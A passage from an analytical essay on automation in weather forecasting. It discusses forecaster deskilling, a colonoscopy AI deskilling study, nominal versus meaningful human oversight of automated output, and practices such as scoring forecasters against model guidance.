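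The graph cannot distinguish between these explanations because it shows scores only for the finished charts, which combine the model's work with the forecasters'. Suppose the model alone had an error score of 50 in 1969 and forecasters reduced it to 45. If the scores were still 50 and 45 in 1974, the model had not improved and forecasters were adding as much as before. If the model had improved to 47 while the finished chart stayed at 45, the forecasters' contribution had shrunk from 5 points to 2. The graph would be flat in both cases. Even a smaller contribution would not prove that forecasters had lost skill, because a better model leaves less error for them to remove.

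The second piece of evidence was a graph of forecasts for Chicago from 1942 to 1976, which combined temperature and precipitation into one percentage of correct forecasts. The percentage fell slightly over six years and then rose in the last two. Snellman suggested that Chicago's forecasters had become reluctant to depart from the guidance, and that better MOS then raised the scores again. The changes were small, and the recovery is based on very little data. Most of the curve is a five-year average, but the graph uses a three-year average near the end and 1976 alone for the last point. The decline seems to have begun around 1969, before MOS existed, although the averaging makes the date imprecise.

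Snellman admitted that he needed more information to be confident in his reading, and he joked about how easily one can explain such a curve. Chicago's forecasts improved significantly after 1951, the year he left the office's staff, but he preferred to credit the office's move into the University of Chicago's meteorology building, where forecasters worked alongside researchers.

His best evidence came from the western states, but forecasters there had probably stopped using their skill rather than lost it. Their rain forecasts for 24 to 36 hours ahead got slightly worse in the winter of 1974–75, which he thought could be another symptom. The forecasts recovered the next winter, when his headquarters began scoring forecasters against MOS, and people can hardly relearn a lost skill in a few months.

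Snellman used "meteorological cancer" to mean forecasters giving up their part in the forecast. Roebber (2019), in *Avoiding AI Autopilot*, a talk to the American Meteorological Society, later defined it as the atrophy of forecasters' skills. Giving up their part in the forecast could lead to atrophy, but it is much easier for a manager to reverse than atrophy is.

### The athlete who never practises

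Snellman's argument about the future is stronger than his graphs. He asked whether a forecaster who just accepts guidance until a critical situation arises can be expected to perform well in it. He compared this to asking an athlete to perform under pressure in a game without ever practising. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British pioneer of numerical prediction, who regretted that forecasters no longer held daily discussions of the weather map. Trainees still learned the theory, but Sawyer wondered whether they gained the insight his generation had got from those discussions.

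*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made a similar argument about industrial plants and aircraft, and explained in more detail why practice matters. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. The failure is also likely to need unusual actions, which makes it harder for a beginner to take over.

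Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to knowledge. People recall things more efficiently when they use them often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. If they are taught in a classroom without practice, they do not properly understand the facts or remember them when they need them. Sawyer suspected much the same of trainees who learned theory without the daily discussion.

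Bainbridge's operators also needed a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Forecasters have a similar custom. In *Masters of Uncertainty*, Daipha describes the outgoing forecaster briefing the incoming one at the screens on the models he chose and why, the dilemmas he faced and the features to watch. The briefing depends on the outgoing forecaster's own understanding, so if he spent the shift passing guidance through, he can tell his replacement little beyond what the guidance already shows.

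Forecasters should lose skill more slowly than the plant operators Bainbridge described. Those operators mostly watched a machine that rarely failed, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A forecaster has to issue a forecast every shift, usually has hours to think about it, and soon learns what the weather did. But if she issues the guidance unchanged, she learns only how good the guidance was, unless she had first formed her own judgment.

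The comparison with an athlete is also imperfect, because an athlete's training resembles the game, while changing a forecast high from 61°F to 60°F on a fair day may be poor preparation for forecasting an ice storm. Such small changes can also make the public forecast worse. Snellman's argument shows that forecasters need practice, not that they should edit every number the public receives. They could practice on old cases or on forecasts that nobody publishes.

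Still, the arrangement that worried him is becoming more likely. Stuart and colleagues expect that, as automated forecasts become more accurate, forecasters will probably choose and alter the guidance only for high-impact events. Forecasters would most need practice for these events. Bainbridge had seen the same difficulty in industry and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

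### Better forecasts and unmeasured skill

Snellman predicted that the official forecast would suffer significantly if weather services pushed people out of the process or stopped motivating them. Forecasters have since handed over much of their routine work, but official forecasts have improved for decades, contrary to his prediction. Stuart and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to advances in atmospheric science, including denser observations, better models and faster computers.

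These gains could hide a large loss of unaided ability. Suppose guidance missed the daily high by 5 degrees on average in 1980 and by 2.5 degrees in 2020, and forecasters reduced the error by 10% in both years. The official error would have fallen from 4.5 degrees to 2.25 whether the error of a forecaster working without guidance had risen from 6 degrees to 8 or fallen from 6 to 5.

The improvement on guidance is better evidence of forecasters' skill than the official score. At the Weather Prediction Center, forecasters kept their lead over two US models on heavy rain for two decades. They could hardly have done this while steadily losing the skills the work required, although better observations and more models to choose from could have made up for some decline. A shrinking lead would be just as hard to interpret, because software might simply have begun correcting errors that people used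 to correct.

A proper test would compare forecasts made years apart, without guidance, by similar people in equally difficult weather. Project Phoenix recreated the working conditions of 1972 but had no scores from forecasters of that time for comparison, so it cannot show whether its forecasters were better or worse at unaided work than their predecessors.

Many veteran forecasters have no doubt that relying on models has eroded skill. The severe-storm specialist Chuck Doswell remarked on the blog Madweather (2011) that fewer forecasters had any idea what to do without models. The blog's author could not imagine how forecasting would work if all the modelling centres crashed for several days. These are opinions from people who learned the trade differently, and older professionals often think that younger ones have had it too easy. An outage of several days is also an extreme test, and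 a forecaster who failed it might still be good at noticing when a working model has gone wrong.

### Skills that newcomers never acquire

Forecasters who started work after MOS arrived may never have learned to forecast without it, so the profession can become less skilled even if no individual forecaster does. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Attention* (2019), on the Mike Smith Enterprises Blog, made a similar complaint about weather forecasting. Its author, who had analysed a chart of a 1974 tornado outbreak by hand, wrote that his generation had largely retired. He thought managers were letting young forecasters use techniques they found comfortable instead of ones proven to give better results.

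Research on expert forecasters gives some idea of what newcomers would be missing. Robert Hoffman, Daphne LaDue and three colleagues, including Roebber, collected much of it in a 2017 book. They drew on the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult case step by step, and on diagrams of how experts connect ideas. According to McCarthy's summary, experience makes forecasters proficient but not necessarily expert. The experts remember a large number of past cases, including failures. They tell one another stories about those cases and often think about the weather in more abstract terms than their colleagues do.

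The book also argues that relying on models and rules of thumb stunts a forecaster's professional growth. This is plausible, because forecasters add a case to their mental library only if they think about it, and someone who passed the guidance through may remember little more than the outcome. But curiosity about the atmosphere may lead some people both to question the guidance more and to become experts, in which case making an incurious forecaster work without models might not make her an expert. The good results of the recent graduates who took part in Project Phoenix suggest that newcomers could still learn to work from observations if they had the training and a reason to use it.

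AI guidance may make it harder for forecasters to learn how the guidance fails. Stuart and colleagues expect that forecasters will have to recognise unrealistic output when an extreme event has little or no precedent in a model's training data, which they say requires expert skill in analysing weather on the scale of a storm or a single county. They also warn that high-resolution models can lead forecasters to accept a prediction as fact, because the simulated radar pictures look like real ones. Roebber proposed AI tools whose output forecasters can interpret physically and use to run different scenarios. If a tool shows the near-ground temperature behind its snow forecast, a forecaster can check a thermometer to see whether that temperature is too low. With only a probability of snow, she can check the final answer but not how the tool reached it.

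### A measurement from endoscopy

The evidence on skill loss from colonoscopy in Poland is closer to a before-and-after test than the evidence from forecasting. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced the software in late 2021. From then on, the software was switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

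The researchers compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the software. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer:

| | Examinations | Share with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
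| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. A commentary published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

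But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, when they do much of their searching.

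The detection rate with AI adds to the doubt. If the software helps and the patients were similar, doctors using it should have found adenomas more often than they had without it a few months earlier. They found them slightly less often, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection in both groups, as could a real loss of skill that the software only partly offset. Some other results were less alarming than the main one. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and doctors found eight cancers after the introduction of AI compared with six before.

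Three months is also a very short time to lose an ability built up over decades. To rule out an unrelated drift over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period, but the same reasoning makes a rapid loss of ability through AI surprising. They suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. This is no better for a patient with a missed adenoma, but a doctor who has stopped concentrating may recover much faster than one who has forgotten what to look for, and Snellman's forecasters recovered within a winter.

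Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution, saying in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may be reallocating their skill. A doctor who can rely on software to spot growths may practise spotting them less and attend more to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what she has found. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Forecasters may similarly have given up some practice in drawing charts and gained practice in comparing models and explaining hazards.

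In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and said that better trials should determine whether the effect is real. Their original paper had already suggested a randomised crossover trial, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without it, and the groups would later swap. Unusual patients or crowded clinics in a given winter would then affect both groups, and a difference between their unaided detection rates would be much easier to attribute to the software.

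## Human oversight in name only

A forecaster can keep all her skills and still have no effect on the forecast if she lacks the time to check it or the authority to change it. Oversight is nominal when a person approves a system's output but has little effect on it. Outsiders find this hard to recognise because a good reviewer of a good system also approves almost everything. In the United States, forecasters still decide which weather warnings go out, but they now contribute so little to the routine forecast four to seven days ahead that the value of their contribution depends on a few minor changes.

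### Why a low change rate proves little

Two other arrangements can leave the same record of very few changes. Under open automation, an organisation publishes a system's output without claiming that anybody reviews each item, though staff may still fix an occasional blunder. Under restrained oversight, a competent reviewer checks the output and is free to change it, but rarely needs to. Either can be sensible. Nominal oversight, unlike open automation, does harm by misleading people who rely on the output into believing that somebody has properly checked it.

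Imagine three offices that each issue 1,000 forecasts from the same guidance and change 20 of them, or 2%. In each office, 40 of the forecasts are for days of dangerous weather. The two offices that claim to review their forecasts also take part in an exercise with ten planted errors:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public hears | A forecaster approves every forecast | A forecaster approves every forecast | The forecasts are automatic |
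| Forecasts changed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Changes on the 40 dangerous days | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Changes that improved the forecast | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Planted errors caught | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Not tested |

Office A has human oversight in name only. Its forecasters would have done about as well by picking 20 forecasts at random and tossing a coin to decide which way to change each one. Office B's forecasters also changed only 20, but they did so mostly on dangerous days, and three-quarters of their changes helped. Office C's staff corrected mistakes they happened to notice, and nobody relied on them to catch the rest.

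A reviewer's change rate is informative only when compared with the number of errors a person could have recognised. A reviewer who changed 20 of the 1,000 forecasts may have caught every such error if 20 forecasts contained one, but at most a tenth of them if 200 did.

### Telling the arrangements apart

A reviewer needs time, information, competence and the authority to change the output, and her approval means little if she lacks any of them. An inspector can check some of these before she reviews any forecasts. For example, someone who has to approve 960 items in an eight-hour shift has 30 seconds for each, however skilled she is.

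Forecasters can have all four and still provide oversight in name only. In 1977, some forecasters simply put the guidance into words, a practice Snellman called "meteorological cancer". They had hours to think, satellite pictures, training and the right to disagree, but they didn't use them. The public could not have known, because the forecasts were in the forecasters' own words.

An inspector can check whether the reviewer contributes anything by looking at what she changed on difficult days and comparing the results with the guidance she started from. If she changes nothing, the official forecast has exactly the same errors as the guidance. If the forecast is consistently better on the same cases, the improvement must come from something she did, though that could just be choosing a second, better source of guidance.

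Without a log of changes, people have to guess what forecasters changed. Mollner (2005), in *Notes on The National Digital Forecast Database Verification*, looked at forecasts of dew point, a measure of moisture, in the western United States. Official errors and MOS errors almost always rose and fell together, which he thought might mean that forecasters rarely departed from MOS. But the errors were also nearly always larger in the afternoon. If afternoon dew points are simply harder to predict, the errors could have risen and fallen together even if forecasters had never seen MOS.

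The most direct test is to plant a faulty output in an exercise and see whether the reviewer stops it. Airports run a similar test by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The reviewer has to have access to evidence that contradicts the planted forecast, since otherwise missing the fault proves nothing. The fault should also be one that a simple program would miss. According to the National Weather Service's *National Digital Forecast Database and Local Database Description and Specifications* (2023), software already records forecasts in which the dew point is above the temperature, which is physically impossible.

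Real faults in the National Blend would make good test cases for reviewers. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) shows a 33-hour forecast for Hurricane Melissa, from the version in use before the spring 2026 upgrade, with a top wind speed below 40 knots. Category 5 begins at 137 knots, so almost any forecaster would notice the error. The paper's example of the season's first heat wave is a harder test. The Blend made already hot forecasts even hotter because its correction still reflected the models' errors from the end of winter and spring. That forecast looks plausible, so a reviewer would catch the error only if she knew about the fault or compared the Blend with something else.

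Ten planted errors are enough to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one, because someone who generally catches half of such errors has only about a 1% chance of catching nine or more. But reviewers who know about a drill will probably look harder than usual, so their good scores are weaker evidence.

### Rules for editing the forecast

Restrained oversight can be a deliberate policy. In 2004, forecasters at the Austin/San Antonio office were spending six to eight hours a day editing gridded forecasts, with little or no gain over MOS. Anderson and Zeitler describe the office's response in *The NWS Southern Region Grid Preparation Policy*. From June 2005, forecasters loaded fresh MOS output twice a day and departed from it only if other guidance seemed far superior or their own analysis had identified a "target of opportunity". They also logged their larger departures and the time they spent.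 The Southern Region adopted a similar policy that September.

These are the percentage improvements of the official forecast on MOS, before and after the policies took effect. A minus sign means that the official forecast was worse:

| | Highs | Lows | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin/San Antonio | 1.0 → 8.4 | −2.5 → 4.1 | −3.9 → 1.4 |
| Southern Region | −0.3 → 4.3 | −3.7 → 0.8 | −3.0 → 1.1 |
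| Other regions | −0.9 → −0.2 | −4.4 → −3.2 | −3.9 → −3.5 |

Forecasters who copied MOS without changes would have scored zero throughout. Before the policy, the region's forecasters scored below zero despite their editing, probably in part because they started from their previous forecast and carried its errors forward. Afterwards they beat MOS on all three elements. At Austin/San Antonio, the editing time for each of the two daily cycles fell from three or four hours to about two.

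Other regions improved by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, so better weather or growing familiarity with the software explains little of the gain. Anderson and Zeitler worked at the office that devised the policy, and some forecasters in the region did not follow it fully. The averages also do not show how forecasters did on dangerous days, but they are still good evidence that people can improve an automated forecast more when they edit it less.

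Rules like these used to vary by region. The Western Region, for example, had its own list of required editing methods (National Weather Service, 2010). In April 2025 the National Weather Service and its employees' union agreed on a common starting point for every office in the contiguous United States. According to the union, offices would start with the National Blend for days zero to seven (NWSEO, 2025). They could still edit the grids and use local tools, for example for lake-effect snow.

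A year later, local offices had a much smaller part in the longer-range forecast. Manikin and Rudack write that the Blend is now the gridded forecast for days four to seven, "with only minor edits" by the Weather Prediction Center in consultation with local offices. The offices still make their own edits for days zero to three, but the service intends to pursue a similar national process for those days soon.

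The National Weather Service generally expects an office to update its grids whenever they no longer represent current or expected conditions, especially in high-impact weather. Regions and offices may add their own criteria. Forecasters should also avoid sudden jumps in the forecast at the border with the next office's area. The usual limit for temperature is a difference of 5°F, or 7°F in hilly country, though forecasters are not supposed to sacrifice accuracy to meet it.

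A forecast goes out even if nobody does any of this. Software alerts an office when its grids are old but merges them into the national forecast anyway, and it fills missing points from the Blend. Part of the official forecast is already openly automated. A central program calculates the national grids of humidity, wind chill and heat index from temperature and other elements, and local forecasters can change them only by changing those inputs.

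Making few edits is probably right at the longer range, because by 2012 corrected guidance was beating the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters on temperatures five to seven days ahead. Whether the center's oversight is restrained or nominal depends on when its forecasters do make changes. If they lower the Blend's temperatures in the first heat wave of the year, and are usually right to, they are doing their job even if they change nothing for the next month. It is hard to see what their approval adds if they leave that forecast alone too.

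Local offices have clear authority over the first three days of the forecast, but some may lack time and experience. The union announced a temporary plan for neighbouring offices to share staff and offer reduced service when too few meteorologists were available. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026) reports that the service is hiring hundreds of entry-level employees after losing about 15% of its staff. A newcomer can see that a grid doesn't match the thermometer, but may not know that the Blend performs poorly along a particular shore in spring. Stuart and colleagues call it a misconception that more automation requires fewer people, because somebody has to understand the technology well enough to repair it.

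Forecasters disagree about how much effort their edits deserve. In *Update VLAB Training Page with "new" version of Edit Retention docs?*, a post on a staff message board, Huyck (2026) praised the grid-building software, saying it "almost makes the process too easy". He wanted up-to-date instructions for preserving edits under the new arrangement for days four to seven. Jeffrey Craven, who heads the Pittsburgh office, replied that preserving them was not worth the effort and that further training in advising people about probabilities would be more useful. Huyck answered that edits would stop mattering one day, but "We're not there yet." If Craven is right, the service would do better to call the grids automatic and spend the time on advice instead of keeping up edits for appearances.

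### Winnipeg's extended forecasts

In 2001 the Winnipeg centre began issuing SCRIBE's forecasts for days three to five unedited. Purcell and Carlsen mention that a meteorologist still occasionally altered a forecast, so even this openly automated product had a change rate slightly above zero.

The centre knew less than it should have when it made the decision. Its figures showed that meteorologists hardly improved temperature forecasts at that range, but its records for rain and cloud were "spotty at best". Managers had to rely on anecdotes or assume that the temperature findings applied to everything else.

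Automation then made the decision harder to check. Once SCRIBE's output was the official forecast, the office had no separate human forecast to compare it with, and it limited its detailed verification to the first two days. The office could learn whether human changes would have improved the forecasts only if someone volunteered to make them unofficially. One forecaster did so in 2004, and a crude program improved the forecasts more than he did.

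That result supports the centre's choice, at least for autumn. The centre could instead have kept a meteorologist on each shift who approved SCRIBE's forecasts without having time to study them. The public would have received nearly the same numbers but trusted them more than it should have. Open automation brought complaints about the program and the decision to use it, both of which managers could address.

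### Warnings

Forecasters have much more control over warnings. When radar shows rotation in a thunderstorm, a forecaster at the local office decides whether to issue a tornado warning and which area it covers. No warning goes out unless she issues one, whereas the Blend's forecast goes out if she leaves the grid unchanged. Since there is no machine draft of the warning for her to approve, it makes little sense to ask how often she changes it.

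A forecaster who controls warnings can still issue inaccurate ones, so a weather service has to count hits, misses and false alarms to measure their accuracy. Her control could also become nominal if software began drafting the warnings and she had ten seconds to approve each one.

Warning work also makes other forecasts harder to inspect. Offices have to put warnings first and keep grid editing from interfering with them. On the afternoon of a tornado outbreak, a forecaster may leave a poor temperature grid alone because she is busy with warnings. An inspector who looked only at the grids might mistake her sensible priorities for oversight in name only.

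### Answering for the machine's output

The Weather Company, a private forecasting firm in Atlanta, went further than the government services. Human editing had delayed its forecasts by at least two hours. Rose, Eck and colleagues explain in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* that the firm considered full automation but thought forecasters still improved the first 60 hours or so of the forecast, especially for rain and unusual weather. In the summer of 2014 it began sending guidance straight to its products, which left forecasters "0 seconds" to check it first.

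Forecasters could still influence the forecasts that customers received. A forecaster drew an area on a map and set a limit, such as no accumulating snow along a lakeshore before evening. Software applied the limit whenever a customer requested a forecast, even if newer guidance had arrived since she set it. She could therefore correct forecasts she had never seen, but she had not approved each one.

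In a June 2015 survey, the firm's forecasters liked much of the new system. One said that a job that used to take up to two hours now took about 30 minutes. Another had struggled to believe that his old edits had helped less than he thought. Their complaints were about information and authority. Customers could receive a new forecast at once, but one forecaster had to wait 20 to 30 minutes to see it as a map. Another said that many corrections were "discouraged (even forbidden)" because they spoiled the look of the maps, though he believed they usually made the forecast far better. Customers and colleagues also wanted to know why the forecast kept changing.

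In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs blame that could otherwise damage the reputation of the system and of the people who built it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

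The record of weather forecasting contains only mild versions of this. An awkward question from a customer is much less serious than an accident inquiry, and in Winnipeg people tended to blame the model for a bad forecast. A forecaster is more likely to become a crumple zone if her name stays on the product after somebody else takes over the power to change it.

### Laws that require a human overseer

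Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks many laws create oversight in name only. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. He cites research suggesting that people mostly cannot do the checking such policies expect of them, and argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

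The reassurance of having a reviewer could do harm. Suppose an agency's tests leave 20 serious faults in a system. The agency then adds a reviewer who catches one fault in ten. Because it feels safer, it cuts back its testing, and 30 faults remain. The reviewer catches 3 and the other 27 reach the public, which is 7 more than if the agency had kept its original testing and hired no reviewer.

Weather forecasting is a partial exception to Green's first criticism, because forecasters at western US airports in 1976 caught far more low cloud than MOS did. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Weather forecasting also shows that this remedy is practical, because a weather service that keeps records of both the guidance and the official forecast already has much of that evidence.

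Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a prominent example of the legal approach, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

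These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The two articles cover authority and competence well. Awareness of automation bias is less promising as a safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. To find out whether oversight is effective, a regulator will have to look at what overseers change, and probably plant some faults to see whether they catch them.

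### What a weak reviewer still provides

Defenders of these rules can reply that even a reviewer who catches few errors is useful, because a named person answers for each decision and someone has a chance to stop the process. The second reason is stronger. A forecaster who misses subtle errors would still hold back a forecast of 35-knot winds for a Category 5 hurricane, and one such catch might justify a year of otherwise pointless approvals.

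Accountability is harder to defend as a reason for nominal oversight, because punishing someone who could not have changed a decision does nothing to improve the next one. Organisations can also make people answerable without having them approve every output. The managers in Winnipeg were responsible for automating the extended forecasts, and meteorologists did not have to pretend that SCRIBE's forecasts were their own.

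People can stop the system before it does harm only if its output is held until someone releases it. The US grids are not held, since even out-of-date ones go into the national forecast. An agency that wants this protection has to accept a delay. At The Weather Company the delay was at least two hours, and the firm was not willing to keep it.

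## Practices that kept forecasters' judgment effective

Meaningful judgment is human judgment that can change the output and improves it in at least some cases that can be identified in advance, since some changes will improve a forecast by luck. A forecaster who changes 100 forecasts by tossing a coin will improve about 50 of them. Her judgment is meaningful only if she can name a kind of case beforehand, such as low cloud in the next 12 hours, and then beat the guidance over all cases of that kind.

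Weather services have tried several ways to keep forecasters' judgment effective. Scoring forecasters against the model guidance and showing them the results every week has the best evidence behind it, and is one of the cheapest. There is less evidence for training without models, practice on past storms, or shared control of severe-storm forecasts. Forecasters also keep the forecast steady from one issue to the next, which accuracy scores don't measure.

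### Scoring forecasters against guidance

By the winter of 1974–75, MOS had almost caught up with forecasters at predicting rain in the western United States. Both had Brier scores about 25% better than climatology, which means always forecasting the usual chance of rain for the place and season. MacDonald found this surprising, because forecasters could see the MOS figure when they chose their own. Some people argued that forecasters should concentrate on warnings and the first 12 hours, and issue the MOS forecasts unchanged after that.

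Snellman's regional headquarters disagreed, and on 1 December 1975 it started a programme called MAN/MOS. Every week it scored the rain probabilities of nine forecast offices, at two stations each, and ranked the offices by their percentage improvement on MOS. Snellman chose this measure so that offices in wet and dry places could compete fairly. In a dry city, both the forecasters and MOS make small errors, regardless of the forecasters' skill.

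Each office also received a list of its recent forecasts beside those from MOS. In late January 1977, for example, the Seattle office gave a 20% chance of rain for a period 24 to 36 hours ahead, and MOS gave 50%. It rained, so the list showed a squared error of 0.64 for the office and 0.25 for MOS. A forecaster who saw this within days could probably still remember why she had given rain such a low chance.

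The offices beat MOS by these percentages:

| | First 12 hours | 12–24 hours | 24–36 hours | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1975 – March 1976 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| March – October 1976 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| October 1976 – January 1977 (season unfinished) | 12.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 |

In the two complete seasons, every office beat MOS at every range, a total of 54 comparisons. In the first winter, the official forecasts were nearly 34% better than climatology, while MOS stayed near 25%. The lead therefore widened because the official forecasts improved.

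Scoring probably helped partly by giving forecasters credit for correctly departing from guidance. Snellman had complained that they seldom received any praise for this. With scoring, their success raised their office's place in a table that eight other offices would read. MacDonald noticed that forecasters still disagreed with MOS after the competition began, but looked at it much more carefully first.

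The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, forecasting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Ranking offices by score weakens this effect a little, because an office in last place near the end of a season can't fall any lower if it makes a few reckless forecasts.

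It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the scoring, because the same programme advised forecasters to stay closer to MOS and taught them its weaknesses through station visits, written notes and a videotape. Forecasters in the region could also consult a bulletin, sent by teletype twice a day, that classified the weather map by type. *Map Types as Aid in Using MOS PoPs in Western U.S* (Brenner, 1976) presented the bulletin as an aid to using the MOS probabilities. MacDonald could compare the results only with earlier years, and for some offices the older records covered more stations.

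The guidance was also weak by later standards. Snellman wrote that MOS rain probabilities in the West left "a lot of room for improvement", and forecasters today would have much less room to improve on a corrected blend of many models. He and MacDonald were judging their own programme, and an editorial note in Snellman's paper describes the region as using the scores to promote the importance of people in forecasting. The scores deserve more trust than the explanation of them, because offices could check the data each week.

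The forecasters' lead over MOS was smaller after the first winter. The novelty may have worn off, but the weather could also explain the change. Summer showers are hard to forecast, and the second winter was probably much drier, since the errors of both forecasters and MOS were far lower.

Sending out the scores took little effort, but managers could easily have misused the rankings. Reno ranked first of the nine offices in the warm season of 1976 and was last by the end of the following January. Portland fell from third in the first winter to eighth in the summer. San Francisco stayed first or second throughout, so the rankings did reflect some real difference between offices. But a manager who used one season's ranks to decide promotions would mostly have rewarded forecasters for the weather they happened to get. Forecasters may also have given extra attention to the two stations that counted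 toward the scores.

### Looking at the weather before the models

In Canada's Project Phoenix, forecasters did better after giving up most of their computer guidance. The Winnipeg office made the programme part of every meteorologist's training. McCarthy and colleagues report that the national weather service then adopted it to prepare forecasters for dangerous weather.

A forecaster who studies the observations first is more likely to make different mistakes from the guidance, and this can make her useful even if she is less accurate than it is. Suppose the guidance for tomorrow's high has a typical error of 4 degrees, and hers is 5. If she averages the two forecasts, then:

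mean squared error = (4² + 5² + 2 × *r* × 4 × 5) / 4

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. With *r* at 0, the typical error of the average is 3.2 degrees, which is better than either forecast alone. With *r* at 0.9, it is 4.4 degrees, which is worse than the guidance alone. Reading the guidance first would usually make her own forecast more accurate, so the actual loss of accuracy in the average would be smaller than the difference between these two figures. But if she mostly repeats the guidance, averaging the two adds very little.

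The same formula shows why the practice suits forecasts for the first day or so. Several days ahead, a forecaster working only from observations might have a typical error of 9 degrees. Averaging her forecast with the guidance would then give a typical error of 4.9 degrees, worse than the guidance alone, even if the errors of the two forecasts were unrelated.

The Western Region's programme, which told forecasters to begin with MOS, had a lot in common with the Phoenix programme in practice, although its advice sounds like the opposite. The Phoenix forecasters also began with an automated forecast. They gave up only the rest of the model output, including the maps that would have given them a ready-made explanation of the weather. Both programmes expected forecasters to find their own reasons for departing from the automated forecast. A forecaster could satisfy both by working out what the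 atmosphere was doing, then opening the guidance and changing it only where it conflicted with her analysis.

McCarthy, who later headed the office, writes that the new training produced a better balance between people and machines and improved overall performance. The improvement is plausible, but its cause is uncertain because the office also began scoring its forecasts in detail in 2001. The later groups scored well during the training week, but those scores do not show how forecasters worked six months later, when they were back at their desks with all their models.

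The main drawback of these practices is the time they take. A forecaster who spends half an hour on satellite pictures before opening the models has less time to compare models or answer a county's questions. She may also grow attached to her first view and defend it against correct guidance. Training also has to compete for money. McCarthy, reviewing a book on expert forecasters, reports its observation that weather services often pay for new models by cutting staff, training and the development of better tools for forecasters.

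### Practice on past storms

A forecaster who only waits for rare events gets very little practice with them. If her area has a major ice storm every five years, she will see about six in a thirty-year career, and she may be off duty for some of them. Replaying old storms can give her more practice in a month than she would otherwise get in decades.

*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can work. The researchers brought forecasters to a US government testbed for three weeks each spring from 2014 to 2017. On most days the forecasters worked through one live event and one archived event, which the researchers replayed at its original speed. The archived storms varied in type, severity and extent. Forecasters thought aloud while they worked and discussed the event with researchers afterwards.

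The researchers used the replays to test new software, so their results show that realistic practice is possible, but not that it improves later forecasts. Testing for that improvement by scoring forecasters on later storms at their own offices would be slow, because the most important events are rare.

Practice cases could easily teach forecasters the wrong lesson, because trainers naturally pick famous storms that the guidance missed. Suppose the guidance fails in eight of ten practice cases but on only one of ten similar-looking days at work. A forecaster who has learned from the practice cases will override the guidance on such days and be wrong nine times out of ten. Training needs to include plenty of days that looked dangerous and came to nothing, and plenty when the guidance was right.

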